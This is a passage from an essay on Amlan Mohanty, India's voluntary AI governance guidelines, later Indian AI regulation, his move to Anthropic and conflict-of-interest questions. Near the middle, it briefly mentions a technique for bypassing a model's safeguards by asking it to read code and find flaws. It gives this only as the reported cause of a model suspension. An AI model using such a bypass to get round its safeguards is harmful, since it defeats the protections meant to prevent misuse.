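Her historical examples are less convincing. She cited corruption at the Medical Council of India, accounting fraud at the IT company Satyam, and the bank fraud involving the jeweller Nirav Modi. All three happened in fields that already had binding law, so they show failures of oversight more than of voluntary codes. She was also a little unfair on redress, because the committee did recommend mandatory complaint procedures. She was right, though, that it left their design to companies and said nothing about remedies.

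Malhotra also wanted AI incident reporting to be mandatory for companies and the results to be public. The committee preferred confidential reporting without the threat of penalties, hoping companies would be more candid. That reasoning has some merit, but the committee also wanted evidence of harm to guide future rules, and a company that fears regulation has good reason not to report its worst incidents.

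Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, complained to DW that the guidelines did not address job losses or discuss market concentration. Their list of risks does omit job losses, as did the five categories in the 2024 paper. The guidelines mention market concentration, but only as one example of a systemic risk.

No member of the committee appears to have answered these critics directly, but the guidelines address part of the criticism. The drafters called voluntary measures one "layer" of protection on top of existing law, proposed extra safeguards for high-risk uses in fields such as health and finance, and accepted that binding enforcement might have to follow. This answers the charge that they had left everything to companies, but it doesn't explain who would protect people in the meantime from harms that the law doesn't cover.

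### From guidelines to rules

The government moved to regulate deepfakes without waiting for voluntary measures. Shortly before the guidelines came out, it had proposed that platforms such as YouTube and Instagram label AI-generated material, with a label covering at least 10% of the display or an audible notice lasting at least 10% of a recording, as Krishnan reported. The final amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules (IT Rules) took effect on 20 February 2026. They require prominent labels but drop the 10% minimum. They also give services three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful material after a court or government order.

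In 2012 Mohanty had objected to a 36-hour deadline that applied equally to piracy and criticism. The new limit is three hours, and it also covers material that isn't AI-generated. The drafting committee had called for immediate action on deepfakes, but it had wanted the AI Governance Group to review the rules on authenticating content and recommend changes. MeitY imposed labelling requirements before that group existed.

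The government set up the group in April 2026 as the AI Governance and Economic Group. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, chairs it, according to Construction World's *Government Constitutes AI Governance And Economic Group*; the drafters had suggested the scientific adviser. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* pointed out that the group has no seats for the Reserve Bank, the Competition Commission or other regulators. This is a substantial change, because the drafters had wanted those regulators in the group and expected them to enforce the rules in their own fields. MeitY set up the expert committee the same month, with the ministry's secretary as chair. The members include industry associations and, as Tech Observer reported, professors from two IITs.

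Other parts of the plan have progressed unevenly. The Press Information Bureau's February 2026 explainer still listed the incident database and a circular on how existing law applies to AI as work to be done. The drafters had left copyright to a separate government committee, which finished its first working paper in December 2025. Its second was months overdue by October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). Later that month, MeitY released a handbook on sharing data for AI training while protecting privacy, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). The drafters had discussed this scheme as an example of building legal requirements into technology, but warned that it could reduce a model's performance and would do little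 about harms that arise after training. The telecom regulator published draft guidelines on AI in its sector on 30 October, according to Rai's *TRAI & AI* (2026).

The government has been reconsidering the committee's main conclusion. Aryan's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (2026) reported that by late April 2026 the new governance group was preparing to call for a single legal framework for AI companies, including developers of large language models. In September, Pattanaik's *From Guidelines to Law* (2026) noted that the government now thought India might need a dedicated AI law. On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month as the basis for regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026).

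The consultation paper had not appeared by 6 December. MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Mohanty's 2024 paper and the guidelines had both made evidence of harm in India the main reason for new rules. The ministry's explanation suggests that it now also gives heavy weight to what the newest models can do.

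## Consulting, Anthropic and conflicts of interest

While Mohanty was researching AI regulation and advising the government on it, he also worked for private clients as an independent consultant.

### Qualia Consulting and Flint Global

Mohanty had his own practice, Qualia Consulting, and was a senior adviser to Flint Global, a London consultancy that helps companies deal with governments and regulators. He listed both roles on the December 2025 version of his personal site. No source gives the year he started either role or confirms that he gave them up on joining Anthropic, though he presumably did.

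In an older version of the site, Mohanty offered to analyse trends, identify risks and advise on strategy. He described his clients only as global companies, think tanks and non-profits. By December 2025 he had replaced that sentence with a description of his network of contacts, including government officials, executives, startup founders, academics, journalists and activists. He named no client in either version, so it is impossible to tell whether he was advising an AI developer while he sat on the guidelines committee.

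Policy consultants commonly advertise their contacts, because clients pay them partly to explain what a government is likely to do. But Mohanty had finished drafting guidelines for the Indian government only weeks earlier, and he listed his NITI Aayog fellowship on the same page. Nothing suggests that he passed confidential information to clients, but his government and consulting work overlapped, and he was open about doing both.

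Both versions of the site have a "Disclosures" section, which Mohanty introduced by writing that he was disclosing certain things "in the interest of transparency". The archived copies don't preserve the list that followed, and no other source reproduces it. He may have named clients there. The list's absence from the archive is no sign that he hid anything.

The guidelines listed him under NITI Aayog, which showed his public role but not his private practice. The committee may simply have preferred government affiliations for members who had them, as it seems to have done for Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India.

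### The move to Anthropic

Mohanty announced his new job in a LinkedIn post in April 2026. According to Lakshmi T's article *Explained* (2026) in the newspaper *The Pioneer*, his title is head of policy and external affairs.

Mohanty said he chose Anthropic because he respected its research and its "safety-first approach to building AI", which matched his own values (Inshorts, *Anthropic hires tech lawyer Amlan Mohanty to lead policy in India*). He also found the people he had met there smart and intellectually honest. He wrote that India mattered to his decision because of its scale and diversity, and because "what works well here can be replicated in other parts of the world" (Telecomlive, *Anthropic appoints Amlan Mohanty to lead India policy, external affairs*).

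Digital Terminal's *Anthropic Names Amlan Mohanty to Lead India Policy* reported that he wrote in his post that spending time inside a leading AI company had strengthened his belief that AI could transform lives and that its risks need careful management. His mention of time inside the company suggests that he had started work a little before the announcement.

Most people in the industry would accept these general statements, and the published accounts of the post mention no particular risk. In 2024 Mohanty and Sahu saw no pressing need to regulate superintelligence, whereas Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI and started a company focused on AI safety research. Mohanty may have become more worried about advanced AI since 2024, or he may think that Anthropic handles ordinary risks well.

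Mohanty described the job as shaping Anthropic's early presence in India and building "trusted partnerships with government, industry and civil society". Digital Terminal's own summary of the job also included discussions of AI governance, responsible deployment and regulation. In January, when Anthropic named Irina Ghose managing director for India, it had said its Indian team would work closely with policymakers.

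OpenAI's first employee in India was also a head of public policy, and Phartiyal (2024), in *OpenAI makes first India hire*, said the job was to lobby the government. Mohanty's job presumably includes lobbying too, in the ordinary sense of putting a company's case to officials.

He appears to have made no public statement about AI policy since the LinkedIn post. Other executives, including Ghose, have spoken for Anthropic in India. Their statements are evidence of the company's position rather than his, and his earlier papers are poor evidence of what Anthropic wants from Indian regulators.

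### Anthropic's dealings with India

Anthropic opened its Bengaluru office in February 2026, two months before it announced Mohanty's appointment. India was by then the second-largest market for Claude.ai, the company's AI assistant. No source links Mohanty personally to any of the events below, but they show the kind of problem a policy head in India handles.

The biggest problem came on 12 June, when Anthropic suspended its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The US government had issued an export-control directive, on national security grounds, barring all foreign nationals from using them. Lakshmi T reported that Anthropic could not apply the ban selectively, so it shut down both models for everyone for almost three weeks. The company said the government had not given it details of the security concern. It believed the cause was a narrow technique for bypassing a model's safeguards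 by asking the model to read some code and find its flaws.

Indian commentators concluded that a foreign government could switch off tools that Indian companies relied on. According to PSU Watch's *US AI export controls wake up call for India to be self-reliant*, Abhay Karandikar, a member of NITI Aayog, said the episode showed that India had to become self-reliant in technology. In the column *The Anthropic Suspension*, Singh (2026), a retired major general, compared the most advanced AI systems to basic infrastructure for the economy and national defence.

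Indian officials raised this "kill switch" with their American counterparts at a summit in Washington later that month. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, told Seth that the Americans had said they would not cut off access to technology once they had provided it (*US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands*, 2026). This is a weak guarantee, since Krishnan said only "I think that was an assurance", and the models were still offline at the time. He also said the Americans were considering a review of models before release, which could keep a model from ever reaching India. In August, Lakshmi T reported that the US had restored Mythos 5 only to selected American organisations.

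A handful of Indian government agencies and companies do have access to a related model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic provides this restricted model for cybersecurity testing through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme that India joined in June 2026 along with 14 other countries.

Anthropic has also begun to work directly with the Indian government. It is helping the National e-Governance Division modernise how the government builds online services for citizens, and it works on cyber defence with CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team. IANS's *Anthropic to open applied frontier AI lab in India in early 2027* (2026) reported both projects on 3 December, along with the company's plan for the lab. A small team of local engineers will start with a few projects for government agencies, research institutions and non-profits. The projects could include tools for health workers,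 farmers and teachers in their own languages, and government portals could be among the first, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic to set up India lab to apply AI to citizen services* (2026).

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, announced the lab during a three-day visit in which he also met Krishnan. Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, when Mohanty was publishing at its Indian centre, but there is no indication that this influenced Mohanty's hiring.

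According to Business Standard's *India must be at the table in the AI debate* (2026), Cuéllar also spoke at the Global Technology Summit in Delhi, where speakers argued that digital sovereignty should give a country more control and resilience without cutting it off from global technology. This position is reasonable, but it also suits a foreign supplier. After June, an Indian official could fairly ask how much control a country has over a model that the US government can withdraw.

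The National e-Governance Division and CERT-In, which are both involved in these projects, come under MeitY, which is also preparing the delayed consultation paper on regulating AI. Anthropic's policy team therefore deals with the ministry as both a partner and a possible regulator.

### The conflict-of-interest question

News of Mohanty's appointment at Anthropic came just over five months after the guidelines were released. He had previously worked for Google, then advised companies while helping to shape policy that affected companies. Nobody appears to have publicly criticised his move, and there is no evidence that he broke a rule or that the prospect of a job influenced his work on the committee. Questions about conflicts of interest would arise for anyone with this career.

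People who worry about such moves usually have incentives in mind rather than bribery. An adviser who may later want to work for technology companies has a reason to avoid recommendations those companies would resent, and may not notice the effect on their own judgement. Paying clients create the same pressure more directly. The adviser also brings the new employer knowledge of which officials matter and which arguments persuade them. Smaller companies and civil society groups can seldom afford to hire someone with that knowledge.

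The result favoured AI developers because the committee relied mainly on voluntary measures and left out the reserve powers and individual rights that Mohanty and Sahu had raised in 2024.

Still, the timing makes it hard to attribute the preference for self-regulation to Mohanty's job at Anthropic. He had supported self-regulation in print well over a year before the company hired him, and the government's draft was already moving toward it when he joined the committee. He had also argued for measures that companies might dislike, such as making voluntary commitments a condition of public contracts.

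His consistency is a weaker answer to the broader worry about industry ties. By 2024 he had already spent about four years at Google and was working as a consultant, so his AI papers cannot show what he would have thought without those ties. Only his early blog posts can, and they were about copyright and censorship, where he sided with students against publishers and with internet users against record labels. This suggests that he generally preferred light rules on technology before he had any employer, but photocopying is a very different subject from AI safety.

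There is also a good case for letting people move between industry and government. The officials and experts Mohanty and Sahu interviewed said the Indian state lacked technical expertise. Someone who has dealt with regulation inside a large company knows which rules would change its behaviour and which it could satisfy on paper. Companies can benefit too, because a policy head who knows Indian law and officials can explain to an American head office why a sudden shutdown did so much damage to trust. Part-time advisers also need other income, so a strict ban on industry work would leave governments with fewer specialists to choose from.

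This is a strong argument for having some people with industry experience on a committee, but it doesn't justify a committee on which several members had such experience and nobody was listed as representing consumers or civil liberties groups. Mohanty's knowledge of companies would have been just as useful if the committee had also included a critic of companies, and his interests would have mattered less.

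In India, senior civil servants need the government's permission to take a commercial job within a year of retiring. This is a condition attached to their pensions, so it would not normally apply to an outside expert like Mohanty. It is unclear whether the committee or NITI Aayog had its own rules on later employment, or asked him to declare his clients.

A similar move in Britain was much more controversial. Matt Clifford, who designed the government's AI action plan and advised the prime minister on AI until 2025, joined Anthropic in 2026 to lead its work with governments outside North America. He planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research and was a paying customer of Anthropic. A member of Parliament called this a "clear conflict of interest", according to The Stack, a technology news site. Anthropic said that Clifford had no part in its dealings with ARIA and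 that ARIA kept them behind an ethical wall, but he gave up the chair in September, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. A writer for openDemocracy, a British political website, called for a compulsory cooling-off period for people who move from policymaking into companies.

The objection to Clifford's chairmanship, that he held two jobs at once, applies much less to Mohanty. CIO Insider described Mohanty's NITI Aayog fellowship in the past tense, and the only outside post it reported him keeping was his teaching at NLSIU. The teaching is a minor conflict, which he can address by telling his students who employs him.

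Out-of-date profiles are a more practical problem. The Centre for Responsible AI still describes Mohanty as a research fellow and independent consultant and credits him with a 2026 report on governing AI agents, but its profile does not mention that he works for a company that sells such agents.

Mohanty will face a harder test when MeitY publishes its consultation paper. Anthropic will probably respond, and Mohanty, as its head of Indian policy, would be the natural person to draft the response. He would then be arguing on a company's behalf about whether India should replace the voluntary approach he helped the government write.
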